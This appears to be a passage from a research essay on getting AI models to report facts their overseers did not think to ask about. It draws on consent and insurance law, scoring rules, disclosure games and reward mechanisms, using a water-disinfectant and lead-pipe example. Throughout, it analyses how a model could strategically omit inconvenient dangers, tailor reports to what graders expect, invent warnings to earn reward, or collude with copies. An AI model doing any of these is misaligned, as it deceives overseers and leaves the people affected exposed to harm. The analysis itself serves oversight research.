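Earlier law had largely let medical opinion decide what patients should be told, except when a patient asked. The Court thought it unrealistic to rely on questions from "a patient who may not know that there is anything to ask about". Patients who know the least are the least able to ask and most need to be told. The Court therefore held that a doctor must take reasonable care to make the patient aware of material risks and reasonable alternatives. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor knows or should know that this particular patient would. In an Australian case that the Court followed, a patient who was already blind in one eye faced a risk of blindness in the other.

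Here the doctor judges relevance before the treatment, but a court has the final word and doesn't have to defer to the profession. The court decides after the injury, when everyone knows which risk came true, but it asks what the patient would have found significant beforehand. The answer can depend on how the risk is described. The Scottish courts had concentrated on the small risk of grave injury to the baby, which was about 1 in 500 for damage to the nerves of the arm and much less for cerebral palsy. The UK Supreme Court looked at the 9–10% risk of the emergency itself, which was dangerous and possibly traumatic for the mother too.

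It also refused to reduce materiality to percentages, because significance depends on the benefits of the treatment, the alternatives and the patient's life. The US Supreme Court similarly declined in 2011 to make statistical significance the threshold for disclosing reports of a drug's harmful effects, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Supreme Court Rejects Bright Lines Materiality Test*. The water team's threshold in the table above also depended on the alternatives, falling from 10% to 3% when one was added.

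The case is a reason to doubt that better relevance judgments will solve the problem of omission. An expert witness supported the doctor's prediction of what her patients would do, and she used that prediction to keep them from doing it. A model steering the city toward approving the disinfectant would need the same skill to identify the fact about lead and omit it.

### Enough to make an insurer ask

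Under the UK's *Insurance Act 2015*, a business buying insurance must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know. A circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer in deciding whether to take the risk, and on what terms. A business that falls short can still meet the duty by disclosing enough to put a prudent insurer on notice that it needs to enquire further, so the business doesn't have to work out every consequence of what it knows.

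A business buying insurance judges relevance before the contract begins, and a court may review that judgment later. The law firm Simmons & Simmons (2026) explains in *The Insurance Act 2015* that the court asks what would have mattered to a prudent insurer at the time of the contract, which formally excludes hindsight. The insurer must also prove that it would have refused the risk or offered different terms. This second test is close to decision-relevance because it concerns what this particular recipient would have chosen. An insurer that proves it would have chosen differently has a remedy even if the business left the fact out innocently.

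Two other rules bear on how an overseer should write a requirement, and the first concerns questions that are too narrow. In a 2025 case that Simmons & Simmons describe, an insurer's form asked about past insolvencies of the business and its partners or directors. The business did not mention the insolvency of some connected companies. The court held that by asking the question in this way, the insurer had given up its right to be told about insolvencies the question did not cover. By the same logic, the model could infer from the water team's three items that the team has no interest in lead. An overseer whose list may have gaps should therefore state explicitly that the items do not limit the report.

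The other rule concerns whose knowledge counts. The only director of a company that owned a ship knew that he faced criminal charges. The Court of Appeal held that the company did not know this, because he only followed the owners' instructions and was not really part of its senior management. An AI system made up of several agents could have the same gap if one agent has read the survey of the pipes and another writes the report. The Act partly closes this gap by providing that a business "ought to know" whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it would reveal. A business also cannot claim ignorance of something it suspected but deliberately avoided confirming. An overseer could similarly treat an AI system as knowing whatever a reasonable search of the system's own records would reveal.

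### What carries over to a model

The reasonable-person standard probably carries over best. A language model has learned from a great deal of human writing, so it can estimate what a sensible water engineer would want to know without knowing what this particular team wants. That estimate is most useful where people already have the concepts, as when a jury imagines how a reasonable shareholder would react to news about the chairman. Nobody can say how a reasonable engineer would react to a variable that has no name unless the model first translates it into consequences she understands.

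Putting the overseer on notice is attractive because it requires less of the model, but it assumes that the recipient knows what to ask next. The prudent insurer is a professional, and the law presumes that she knows what insurers in her field ordinarily know. If the water team were told only that the water will become less oxidising, they would not think to ask about the scale. They would need a chemist to read the report, or the model would have to write its notice for readers who aren't chemists.

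All these duties also guard against reports that are too long. The explanatory notes to the *Insurance Act 2015* mention "data dumps" as well as presentations that are too brief or cryptic, and the UK Supreme Court held that a doctor does not fulfil her duty by bombarding a patient with technical information. This matters more for a model, which can easily produce a thousand pages. Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft guide to what companies should report about their use of AI, goes further and advises companies to disregard any requirement in a reporting standard that would produce immaterial information. That is sensible for a company whose auditors and investors can question its judgment. Giving a model the same freedom to drop required items would be risky, because the overseer cannot tell whether an item was dropped because it was immaterial or because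 it was inconvenient.

Warning signs that turn out to be harmless are a harder case. In the TSC dispute, the lower court wanted shareholders to hear about share purchases that suggested price manipulation and judge for themselves. The US Supreme Court disagreed because, without manipulation, omitting the purchases could not have made the statement misleading. Under English insurance law, by contrast, even unfounded allegations may be material if they would affect a prudent insurer. The insurance rule seems safer for a model, because if it dismisses a warning sign about the pipes and leaves it out of the report, the overseer has no other way to learn about it.

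What a court learns afterwards is the part that transfers least to models. In *Montgomery*, the doctor told the court what she had known and why she had kept it back. The overseer has doubts about a model's account of its own knowledge, although records of its work may help. Most lawsuits also begin because something visibly went wrong. If the probability of a lead release is 0.3, then in seven cases out of ten no lead will reach the taps, and nobody will have a reason to check whether the model left out the forecast. This also limits what fines after the event can do. When lead does reach the taps, it may take years to show, but an automated grader has to score the report within minutes.

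## Why penalties for omission need a list

Suppose a grader could see everything the model knows, which no real grader can, and deducted points for whatever the report left out. The water model would still have no reason to mention lead, because the deduction also depends on the required list.

### The penalty written out

Let L be the required list, K the set of things the model knows, and D the set of things it discloses. A simple reward for a report is

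reward = accuracy − λ × |(L ∩ K) \ D|.

The part between the bars counts the items that are in both L and K but not in D, and λ is the price of each one. Suppose the water team adds an item on earthquakes, which the model knows nothing about, and the model leaves out the cost:

| Item | In L | In K | In D | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | yes | yes | yes | 0 |
| Cost | yes | yes | no | λ |
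| Earthquakes | yes | no | no | 0 |
| Lead release | no | yes | no | 0 |

Raising λ from 10 to 10,000 greatly increases the penalty for leaving out the cost, but there is still no penalty for leaving out lead. The accuracy term can even make the model less likely to mention lead, since every extra claim could be wrong.

If the overseer drops L and penalizes every item in K that is missing from D, omitting the lead release carries the same penalty as omitting the colour of a pump. A model that tracks a million variables and can write without limit will then disclose all million, with the lead release somewhere among them. If length also carries a penalty, the overseer has to set a higher penalty for omitting the lead release than for omitting the pump's colour, so that the model can choose what to include, and a table of such penalties is a required list with weights.

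### Scoring rules have the same gap

A proper scoring rule grades forecasts so that a forecaster gets the highest expected score by reporting the probabilities she believes. One example is the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability that the report gave to what happened. Its maximum is 0. A model whose own estimate for an outcome is 90% has an expected score of −0.33 if it reports 90%, but −0.47 if it reports 99%.

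A scoring rule needs a partition to score, even though it seems to get honesty without a list of possible lies. Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "yes, yes, yes" on the team's eight cells and 0.30 to a lead release, whatever happens to the other items. All three items turn out well. The table shows the scores for a model that reports 0.30 for lead and for one that falsely reports 0.01.

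| Probability reported for lead | Score on eight cells | Score on sixteen cells if lead is released | Score on sixteen cells if the scale holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.11 | −1.31 | −0.46 |
| 0.01 | −0.11 | −4.71 | −0.12 |

With sixteen cells, pretending lowers the model's expected score by 0.78, calculated from its own probabilities. With eight cells, neither pretending nor leaving lead out altogether lowers the expected score. The sixteen-cell score is the eight-cell score plus the logarithm of the probability reported for what the lead did, and the team's partition omits that second term. Other proper scoring rules have the same gap when applied to eight cells, because the score depends only on the probabilities for those cells and on which cell is true.

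The model's information about the scale may still affect its score indirectly, since a weaker oxidiser may also kill fewer microbes. An honest model would then raise its figure for pathogens from, say, 2% to 6%. The team would see the 6%, but the model would get no credit for explaining it.

### Reading silence as bad news

Economists have a well-known argument that penalties for omission may be unnecessary. Shishkin, Titova and Zhang (2026), in *Withholding Verifiable Information*, trace it to papers that Grossman and Milgrom published separately in 1981. It applies to a sender who can prove any true claim and cannot lie, but can stay silent.

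Suppose a supplier offers the city a disinfectant whose value to the city is equally likely to be $30 million, $20 million or $10 million. The supplier knows the actual value and can prove it, and the city will pay whatever it expects the disinfectant to be worth.

1. If every supplier stayed silent, the city would pay the average, 20. A supplier with a product worth 30 would do better to prove it.
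2. Silence now means that the product is worth 20 or 10, so the city pays 15 for it. A supplier with a product worth 20 would do better to prove that.
3. Silence now means 10. The supplier with the worst product gets 10 whether it speaks or not, and the city has learned everything.

Economists call this unravelling. It is attractive for oversight because the overseer doesn't have to know K. She only has to assume the worst answer that a blank or vague entry allows. If the water model leaves the pathogen item empty, or writes "within limits or slightly above", the team can assume that pathogens will exceed the limit.

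Even for items on the list, several conditions have to hold, including that proof is cheap enough. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows that a cost rules out unravelling only if it is large enough to offset the benefit of disclosing. In the example, suppose proof costs 6. If the city pays silent suppliers 10, the supplier with a product worth 20 still gains by proving it, since 20 − 6 = 14. If the city pays silent suppliers 15, that supplier stays silent and the city's price is correct on average. Either outcome can persist. If proof costs 12, full disclosure is impossible, because the same supplier would be left with 8, less than the 10 it could get by staying silent.

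The receiver must also know that the sender has evidence. Jiang (2019), in *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces*, describes a hedge fund that trades privately before it opens to investors. Investors don't know when the trading began, so the manager can leave out the early months. In the supplier example, suppose half of all suppliers have no test results and can't prove that they have none. The supplier with the worst product can then hide among them, and the city pays a silent supplier 17.5. This problem is probably common with models, since an overseer often can't tell whether a model has no forecast or is withholding one.

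Shishkin and colleagues show that withholding can also succeed when the receiver has only a few possible actions. Suppose the price is fixed at 18 and the city can only accept or refuse. If all suppliers are silent, the city expects a value of 20 and accepts. Suppliers with better products gain nothing by proving their quality, because the city buys anyway, and the supplier with the worst product makes a sale too. Full disclosure remains possible if the city assumes a silent supplier's product is worth 10, so an overseer who approves or rejects proposals should announce in advance that she will treat blanks the same way.

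Finally, the argument assumes that the sender can prove true claims and cannot make false ones. A supplier may have certified test results, but a model that predicts what pipe scale will do next year usually has no comparable proof.

### What the receiver must know could be missing

In all these cases, the city knows what the supplier might be keeping back. Investors in the hedge fund don't know how many bad months the manager cut, but they know he could have cut some, so they discount the record. The water team doesn't discount for lead, because it hasn't considered lead. It can see a blank next to "pathogens" in the report, but the report has no entry for lead that could be left blank.

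*Dynamic Awareness* (Halpern and Piermont, 2020) gives the example of restaurants with hygiene grades from A to F. Restaurants with an A will post it, then those with a B will post theirs to avoid looking worse, and so on down the scale. But a diner who has never heard of the grades can't conclude anything from a missing one. A restaurant with a B may even prefer that she not learn about them, because she might assume the system is pass-or-fail and read a B as a fail, although it is better than average. Similarly, a model might not report a small problem because it expects the overseer to overreact to an unfamiliar one.

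Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2021) formalize this in *Prudent Rationalizability in Generalized Extensive-form Games with Unawareness*. Their method eliminates strategies in rounds. In each round, a player keeps only strategies that are best replies to some belief that gives positive probability to every remaining strategy of the other players. When everyone is aware of everything, this reproduces the steps of the supplier example and ends in full disclosure, but unravelling may fail when the receiver is unaware of one dimension of the information.

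If the sender does not mention the dimension, the receiver sees a smaller game tree that leaves out both the dimension and the sender's option of mentioning it, so the receiver cannot ask why the sender stayed silent. If the sender does mention it, the receiver sees the larger tree and can ask why the sender brought it up.

An overseer can reply that she knows there may be things she hasn't thought of. Halpern and Piermont's logic allows for this with placeholders for the propositions she is missing. Suppose the city deducts 3 from every price for problems it can't name. A supplier whose disinfectant will release lead loses 3, but so does one whose disinfectant won't, because neither report mentions lead. The safe supplier might recover part of the deduction by bringing up lead and proving there is no danger. The unsafe supplier still does best to say nothing, and the city can't hold its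 silence against it. To penalize silence about unlisted matters heavily, the city would have to deduct so much that it refused nearly everything.

### An experiment with an unmentioned feature

Li and Schipper (2017), in *Disclosure under Unawareness*, tested the theory on 378 participants at the University of California, Davis. In each round, a seller offered an object at $4 a unit, and a buyer chose how many units to buy, from one to four. The seller knew whether the object's quality was 2 or 3, and could send a vague message such as "2 or 3" but not a false one. After fifteen rounds, the object also had a feature, a or b. In one treatment the experimenters told both players about the feature, and in the other they told only the seller.

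When an object has quality 2 and feature a, the best purchase is one unit, which pays the buyer $14 and the seller $4. A buyer who knows that the quality is 2 but has never heard of the feature will buy two units, expecting $16, but she and the seller will each get $8. The theory therefore predicts that sellers will never tell an unaware buyer about the feature, while aware buyers will always work out the truth.

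Unravelling occurred in 15 of 35 such cases (43%) with aware buyers and 5 of 23 (22%) with unaware buyers. The difference is in the predicted direction, but by Li and Schipper's one-sided test, chance alone would produce one at least that large about 8% of the time. They call it marginally significant and ask for more data.

The 43% is far below the predicted 100% because of how buyers responded. This object is the worst possible one, so every truthful message about it is consistent with the worst case. By the definition of unravelling, the outcome with an aware buyer then depends only on whether she buys one unit, and in more than half the cases she did not. *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025) reports a similar pattern from earlier experiments in which only one attribute mattered. Senders often withheld unfavourable information, and receivers remained too optimistic about what was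 undisclosed. A human overseer therefore shouldn't rely on her own suspicion, even for items on her list. Treating every blank as the worst answer would be safer, and an automated grader could apply that rule without exception.

The 2025 version of Li and Schipper's paper reinterprets the main result. The data still fit the prediction, but mostly because buyers became confused when sellers naively told them about the feature. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that people exploit each other's unawareness, but it suggests that a new item in a report may not help an overseer who has to understand and act on it at once.

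### When an agent prefers an unaware principal

Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, work out when a supplier can gain by telling a buyer about something she hasn't considered. The supplier knows his own cost per unit, but the buyer has thought of only some of the costs he might have. Before she offers him a choice of contracts, he can tell her that other costs are possible without revealing his own. If she knows of costs of 0.99 and 1.99, for example, he can tell her that 2.99 is also possible.

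If the principal is unaware only of higher costs, every agent with one of these costs will tell her, because otherwise her contracts would pay him too little to accept. When there are three possible costs and she is unaware of the highest, the two cheaper agents will also tell her, because they look better next to a more expensive agent and so earn more. With more than three costs, cheaper agents may not tell her, because once told, she may concentrate on expensive agents and stop offering a contract that suits a cheap one.

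If she is unaware only of lower costs, no agent tells her. A simplified version with one job at a fixed price shows why. The job is worth $45,000 to her, and she thinks it costs the agent $20,000 or $30,000, with equal probability. An offer of $30,000 is certain to succeed and leaves her $15,000. An offer of $20,000 leaves her $25,000 but succeeds only half the time, so she offers $30,000. If she learns that the cost may also be $10,000 and considers all three equally likely, an offer of $20,000 succeeds two times in three and is worth about $16,700 to her, so she lowers her offer. No agent gains by telling her, because one whose cost is $10,000 or $20,000 is paid $10,000 less, and one whose cost is $30,000 loses the job.

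The same reasoning suggests that a model whose reward rises when the team approves its proposal has reason to mention an unconsidered danger in a rival disinfectant, but no reason to mention lead in the one it proposed. A model that benefits from a generous time budget likewise has no reason to tell the overseer that it could do the work in a tenth of the time. Whether training gives a model such a stake in the decision is a separate question. A model without one has no reason to hide the lead, but under the formula above it has no reason to report it either.

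Li, Peitz and Zhao find that mandatory disclosure in ordinary markets makes unaware consumers better off, at least if it does not change which firms enter the market. A regulator who has studied the product can impose it because she knows what to require. The water team would need someone in her position who had already thought of pipe scale.

### Demanding "anything else important"

The overseer could add a clause to her list that requires the model to report anything else important. Whoever grades the report then has to decide whether the model has complied.

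If the report doesn't mention lead, the grader has to think of lead herself before she can deduct anything. The clause therefore adds to L only the items that would occur to her. Those items are still a list, but it is in her head, where nobody can inspect it or notice that it omits pipe scale.

The clause still has some value because the model can't inspect that list either. Suppose the model loses λ for each omitted item the grader thinks of, and c for the length of each item it includes. It should then report an item if the probability that she will think of it is greater than c/λ. With c = 0.5 and λ = 10, this threshold is 5%, so the model leaves out pipe scale if there is a 1% chance that she will think of it. Raising λ to 100 lowers the threshold to 0.5%, so the model reports the scale and every other item with more than a 0.5% chance of occurring to her. A severe penalty can therefore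 make the model report items the grader is unlikely to think of, but not items she has no chance of thinking of, and it makes the report much longer.

The threshold also depends on how likely the grader is to think of an item, not on how much harm the item could do. A model trained this way learns to predict what graders have in mind. It might report a worry about taste that graders often raise and omit a lead release that none of them has ever raised. Such a model resembles the human simulator, the reporter that works out what people will believe instead of what is true, except that every statement in the model's report can be true.

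### A grader model that writes its own list

A second AI system could write the list instead. It has probably been trained on more corrosion chemistry than anyone on the water team has read, so it may well add an item on lead. This may be the best available reply when the knowledge exists somewhere in the literature, and having a second system write the list takes little enough effort to repeat for every decision.

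A grader helps more if it and the team miss different things. Suppose each overlooks 30% of the important items. If their oversights are independent, both miss only 9% of the items. But if the grader learned what matters from people much like the team, it may overlook the same 30% and catch nothing the team missed. The general manager of the Washington Aqueduct said that nothing in the water treatment literature predicted the trouble there. If that was right, a grader trained on that literature before November 2000 would have had the same gap as the people who ran the aqueduct.

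A grader weaker than the model may lack the concepts the model uses to describe the danger. A copy of the model has those concepts, but it may also share the model's tendencies. If the model never combined its information about the scale with its information about the water's chemistry, its copy may not either. And if training has led the model to leave out facts that count against its proposals, a copy could leave the same facts off the list.

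Someone also has to judge the grader's list. If the developers train the grader by comparing its lists with expert-approved lists, the grader's reward contains its own L. The experts may recognise a good item that only the grader thought of, but they can't penalise the grader for omitting an item that they haven't thought of either.

### Fines after discovery

The overseer could instead wait and fine the model if an omission comes to light. This has the advantage that nobody has to think of lead in advance, because it is added to the list when it reaches the taps.

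Suppose the model gains g by staying silent, the probability of discovery is d, and the fine is F. For a model that maximises its expected reward, the fine deters silence only if

d × F > g.

If omitting a forecast gains 1 and the probability of discovery is 0.05, the fine must exceed 20 to deter the omission. A probability of 0.05 is not unusually low. If the probability of a lead release is 0.3, and investigators would trace one release in six back to the omitted forecast, the probability of discovery is 0.3 × 1/6 = 0.05.

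A developer can set the fine F as high as she likes in training, but the model has to encounter fines to learn from them. If d is 0.001, F must exceed 1,000, and a training run with a thousand such omissions has a 37% chance of including no fine, in which case training has only rewarded the omissions.

The overseer must also decide whether to fine a model for omitting a danger it didn't know about. If she fines it only for knowing omissions, she has to establish what it knew, perhaps years after it wrote the report. If she fines it for every harm the report omitted, she can skip this step, and the model has a reason to look for dangers as well as report them. But she will also punish an honest model for harms nobody could have foreseen, and the model's best protection will be to list every danger it can imagine.

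Timing is a more serious obstacle. In the version of Li and Schipper's experiment run in China, buyers whose sellers had kept quiet about the feature learned from the results page that the seller could have mentioned it and had chosen not to, as the screens in the 2025 online appendix show. But this was the last round, so nobody could act on the information. Training has a similar problem, because an episode usually ends, and the model gets its reward, long before most harms would show. By DC Water's dating, lead in Washington took about nineteen months to exceed the limit. A developer who waited that long to score a report would probably have replaced the model by then.

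She could speed things up by scoring the report against a simulated waterworks, which can run through nineteen months in a second. But lead can reach the simulated taps only if the simulator's builder included the scale in the pipes.

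## Paying the model to extend the list

The overseer can also reward a model for reporting something she had not thought of. She can penalise it for leaving out lead only if lead is on her list when she grades the report, but to reward it for mentioning lead, she only has to recognise that lead matters once she reads about it, which the water team could easily do. Setting the size of the reward is harder, because it has to make up for whatever the model loses by reporting the item, and she must promise it before she knows what the item will be.

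### An auction that rewards silence

Suppose a city has one machine that adds orthophosphate to water to coat the pipes, and two districts are competing for it. A model bids for each district. The machine would reduce rust in both, but only West has lead pipes. East's model has identified that the new disinfectant could release lead, and West's model has not. The machine is worth $5 million to East. West's model values it at $2 million for reducing rust, but would value it at $9 million if it accounted for lead.

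Economists have a standard way to get honest bids, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment. Every agent reports what each possible outcome is worth to it, and the mechanism picks the outcome x with the highest total. Agent i then receives

Σ_{j≠i} v_j(x) + y_i.

Here v_j(x) is the value that agent j reports for x, and y_i is an amount that i's own valuation cannot affect. Adding i's own value for x gives i a payoff equal to the total value to everyone plus y_i. Agent i therefore does best when the mechanism maximises the true total, so it has no reason to misstate its value. In Clarke's version, y_i is minus the highest total the others could have had if i's wishes did not count, so each agent pays for the harm it does to the others. When there is only one object, the winner pays the second-highest bid.

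If both models bid honestly, East bids $5 million and West bids $2 million, so East wins, pays $2 million and gains $3 million. If East's model mentions lead, West bids $9 million, wins and pays $5 million, and East gains nothing. The payment gives each model a reason to bid honestly for its own district, but East's model still loses $3 million by telling West's model about lead. If it doesn't, the machine goes to East, where it is worth less.

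### Pooling what the agents are aware of

Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, solve this with what they call a dynamic elaboration mechanism, which lets agents revise their reports as they learn of new items:

1. Each agent reports the items it is aware of and what they are worth to it. West's model reports a value of 2 for less rust. East's model reports 5 for less rust and also lists lead, which is worth nothing to East.
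2. A mediator combines the items from all the reports into one list, the pooled awareness, and sends it to every agent.
3. Each agent restates its valuation, covering at least everything on the pooled list. It may add further items but cannot change its earlier answers. West's model keeps its 2 for rust and adds 7 for lead.
4. When a round brings no changes, the mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total value and settles the payments.

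The payments add a term, a_i, to the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves payment. If exactly one agent is the first to report everything on the final list, it receives a bonus, and the other agents share the cost equally. If two agents tie for first by reporting everything in the same round, neither receives a bonus, because neither could have kept the items hidden by staying silent. The bonus equals the most the agent could have gained by reporting less, over all possible valuations, and is never below zero.

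In the example, each model has only one possible valuation with lead on the list and one without it, so the bonus equals the $3 million East loses by speaking.

| $ million | Nobody mentions lead | East's model mentions lead |
|---|---|---|
| Reported values (East, West) | 5, 2 | 5, 9 |
| The machine goes to | East | West |
| Payment to the city | East pays 2 | West pays 5 |
| Bonus | none | West pays East 3 |
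| East's gain | 3 | 3 |
| West's gain | 0 | 1 |

Pram and Schipper prove that with these payments, truthful and complete reporting is a "conditional dominant strategy" for every agent. The mechanism, which needs only three rounds, then picks the outcome with the highest total value, given everything the agents are jointly aware of. The designer doesn't have to be aware of any of it in advance. She can promise to pick the best outcome given whatever comes up, even though she can't promise a particular outcome for situations she has never imagined, and a court could check afterwards that she kept her promise.

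An ordinary dominant strategy does at least as well as any alternative, whatever the other agents do. But West's model cannot choose a complete strategy at the start, because it cannot plan for a round in which lead is on the list. Pram and Schipper therefore require truthful reporting to be dominant at every point in the process, judged by the outcomes the agent can conceive of at that point. Dominance allows ties, and East's model gains exactly $3 million whether it speaks or not. If other valuations were possible, the bonus would cover the largest possible loss, so East's model would often gain by speaking. To compute the bonus, however, the mediator has to know which valuations are possible once lead is on the list.

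The guarantee is weaker for an agent that suspects others of knowing things it doesn't. Suppose West's model knows that the disinfectant can kill aquarium fish, which doesn't affect the machine's value. Each model reports the item it knows about, and the pooled list now contains both lead and fish. Neither model reported the whole list before the other, so neither receives a bonus, and East loses the machine without getting anything in return. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because East's model was unaware of the danger to fish and could not foresee the result. But a model that suspected the other knew something more could wait for the other's report and then be the first to report the complete list. If both models wait, their first two reports are the same, and the process stops before either has mentioned lead.

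An agent that learns something can also lose by taking part. If the machine were worth only $7 million to West with lead considered, West would still pay $5 million to the city and $3 million to East, and lose $1 million. Pram and Schipper acknowledge that an agent that suspects this might refuse to join. In their version for procurement, where suppliers compete to sell to one buyer, the buyer pays any bonus herself and no supplier can lose by taking part. This version is probably closer to oversight, where the person who wants the information offers the reward.

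### Contractors who notice design flaws

People who buy complex projects often know that their plans have flaws they cannot see. *Procurement with Unforeseen Contingencies* (Herweg and Schmidt, 2018) studies cases where the contractors can see them. It cites Boston's Big Dig highway project, where more than 3,200 design flaws required renegotiation and added $1.1 billion in unplanned costs. At Berlin's new airport, a construction company that had already won its contract pointed out that the planned escalators were two feet too short, and asked for a large price increase to fix them. The airport refused and accused the company of deliberately hiding the flaw. The company built the escalators as planned, and three extra steps made up the difference. Herweg and Schmidt admit that the evidence is mostly anecdotal, since contractors have legal reasons not to say what they knew.

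Suppose the city publishes a design for a disinfection plant and forgets to include orthophosphate dosing. The flaw will cost the city $20 million if nobody fixes it. Fixing it costs $3 million before the city signs a contract and $8 million afterwards. Contractor A, who has noticed the flaw, could build the original design for $30 million. Contractor B, who has not noticed it, could build the same design for $27 million.

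If A says nothing and wins, it can renegotiate once the city has no other builder to turn to. Fixing the flaw late is worth 20 − 8 = 12, so A gains 6 if the two sides split this equally. A can therefore bid 24. In an auction where the lowest bidder wins and receives the second-lowest bid, A beats B and receives 27. It loses 3 on the building but gains 6 from the renegotiation. The more expensive contractor builds the plant, and the flaw is fixed late. If B's cost had been 22, B would have won, and the flaw would have been found only when the plant was nearly finished.

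Herweg and Schmidt propose that contractors first send any flaws they have found to an independent arbitrator in sealed envelopes. The arbitrator checks each flaw and estimates what it would cost. If only one contractor reports a flaw, it receives what it could have gained by hiding it, which is 6 here. If both report it, neither is paid for it. The city then corrects the design and auctions it. B wins with a bid of 30 and receives 33, which is A's bid. Including A's reward, the city pays 39, compared with 41 under the first auction (27 for the building and 14 for the renegotiated repair). Because each flaw is rewarded separately, two contractors who find different flaws both earn something, so neither has a reason to wait for the other.

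The city does not need to know what flaws are possible, but an expert must be able to confirm any flaw that someone points out and make an unbiased estimate of its consequences. The city must also know roughly how a renegotiation would divide the gains. It must commit to paying, because it no longer needs to buy the information once it has read the envelope. Two contractors that found the same flaws could collude by dividing them up and each claiming to be the only one reporting its share. Herweg and Schmidt think this is hard to arrange, because a contractor would have to describe the flaws it found to a rival, who could then claim to have known about them already. They prove their results mathematically but do not test the mechanism in an experiment, so their work does not show whether real contractors would report as the theory predicts.

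The reward of 6 is enough to make A report a flaw it has already found, but too little to make it look hard for new ones. An early warning is worth 20 − 3 = 17 to the city and the contractors together. Herweg and Schmidt show that paying the sole reporter this full amount gives contractors the right incentive to search, provided each correctly anticipates how hard the other will look. If the late repair cost 14 instead of 8, an early warning would save more money, but the reward of 6 would fall to 3 because there would be less to gain from renegotiating. An overseer who wants a model to investigate the pipes should therefore base the reward on the value of the warning rather than on what the model gives up by reporting it.

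### Invented items

Pram and Schipper assume that an agent can hide things it is aware of but cannot report awareness it lacks. The theorem depends on this assumption because, if no one can report more than the complete truth, a large enough reward for reporting more will lead agents to report the complete truth. Herweg and Schmidt similarly assume that contractors can report only flaws they have observed.

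A language model can name a plausible danger on request, whether or not anything in its world model supports it. It can do this without saying anything false, since "The disinfectant may or may not damage hospital equipment" is true whatever happens. Pram and Schipper use a similar sentence to explain the difference between awareness and information. A builder who says that digging near a railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded bomb gives the buyer no information, because the statement rules nothing out, but may make the buyer aware of a new possibility. A model rewarded just for raising new ideas could therefore earn reward with any number of such sentences.

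Pram and Schipper reply that irrelevant items don't change the choice, and that a modified mechanism can ignore them when it computes the payments. This is easy in their setup because agents know what a new item is worth to them as soon as they hear of it. They concede that working out an item's worth may take substantial effort in practice. The water team would have to investigate the hospital equipment before calling it irrelevant, and the model could list fifty more items in that time.

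Paying only for items that an arbitrator confirms is more promising. Suppose the model receives 1% of the harm that a confirmed warning prevents, and loses a deposit of $20,000 for each warning that the arbitrator rejects. (These terms are invented, and they treat the model as if it maximised its expected reward.) A lead release would cost $100 million, so a confirmed warning earns $1 million. If p is the model's probability that the danger is real, and the arbitrator always judges correctly, reporting pays when

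p × 1,000,000 > (1 − p) × 20,000,

which holds above about 2%. For an odd taste that would cost the city $100,000, the reward is only $1,000, and the model should speak only if it is at least 95% sure. This is a real improvement on a clause demanding "anything else important", where the model's best threshold depended on whether the grader would think of the item. Here it depends on how likely the danger is and how much harm it would do.

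By the same arithmetic, a model that invents a danger as serious as lead gains on average if the arbitrator wrongly confirms more than about 2% of such inventions, and training would reward whatever style of invention the arbitrator tends to confirm. The arbitrator must also be able to confirm real dangers. A tape measure is enough to check an escalator, but checking a forecast about pipe scale may mean running the new water through old pipes for months. If the arbitrator can confirm only one in ten real warnings about lead, the probability of danger at which the model gains by giving a warning rises from 2% to about 20%, and the deposit discourages honest warnings along with invented ones. Any trial of such a reward should count unfounded warnings as well as new items, since a model can raise the number of new items by inventing more.

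### Shared blind spots

Pooling helps most when the agents know different things. Pram and Schipper give the example of two contractors bidding on a project with three cost items, a, b and c. One knows only of a and b and estimates 64, while the other knows only of b and c and estimates 67. After pooling, both can price all three items, and their estimates rise to 80 and 86. If both had known only of a and b, pooling would have added nothing.

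Models trained on similar data may overlook the same things, just as a grader model may overlook whatever the team overlooks. If each of ten models has a 30% chance of noticing the lead release, at least one will notice it 97% of the time if their chances are independent, but only 30% of the time if they are effectively copies of one another. The overseer cannot tell which case she is closer to by counting the models.

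Using copies also weakens the incentive to search, because only a model that reports an item alone earns the reward. When one copy notices the lead, so do the other nine, and none of them earns anything. Even with ten independent models, exactly one would notice the lead only 12% of the time, so the reward gives each little reason to search. Herweg and Schmidt suggest that it may be better to limit how many sellers have an incentive to look. The overseer could reward every model that reports the item, but she would then give ten rewards for one warning.

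Copies may also find it easier to collude. A contractor has to reveal what it knows to a rival before they can divide the flaws, but a copy can predict what the other copies have found, so two copies could follow the same rule for dividing the items without exchanging a message.

### Rewards for a trained model

These mechanisms assume that agents value money on the same scale as everything else, so that a payment of $3 million exactly makes up for a loss of $3 million. In training, the overseer can do a similar calculation if the model's only stake is the reward she gives it. Suppose it receives 10 points when the team approves its proposal, and mentioning lead lowers the chance of approval from 0.9 to 0.2. Mentioning lead then lowers its expected reward by 7 points, so the reward for a confirmed warning has to be higher than 7.

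But a training reward changes the model's behaviour rather than giving it money to spend, and the trained model may pursue something other than points, such as getting its proposals approved. Nobody knows how to calculate what would compensate it for giving that up. Once the model is in use, it may not receive any reward, and the overseer then has to rely on habits the model formed in training. It may have learned to volunteer bad news in general, or only the kinds that the arbitrator used to confirm.

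The water team has only one model, so it can't pool awareness across several. Pram and Schipper describe a mechanism by Piermont (2024) for this case. In each round, an expert decides whether to reveal a new consideration, and the decision-maker then proposes a new contract, which the expert can accept or reject. They say this can also lead to efficient outcomes. But like the larger mechanism, it can only bring out considerations the expert already has in mind.

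Pram and Schipper's theorem likewise guarantees the best choice given what the agents are jointly aware of. If neither East's model nor West's had identified lead, East would have got the dosing machine for $2 million, and this would have been efficient by the theorem's standard.

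## Tests of omission where the list is known

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure how much AI systems leave out of what they write. To compute an omission rate, researchers first have to list what a complete report would contain. The penalty formula required the same kind of list.

### Inventions are easier to count than omissions

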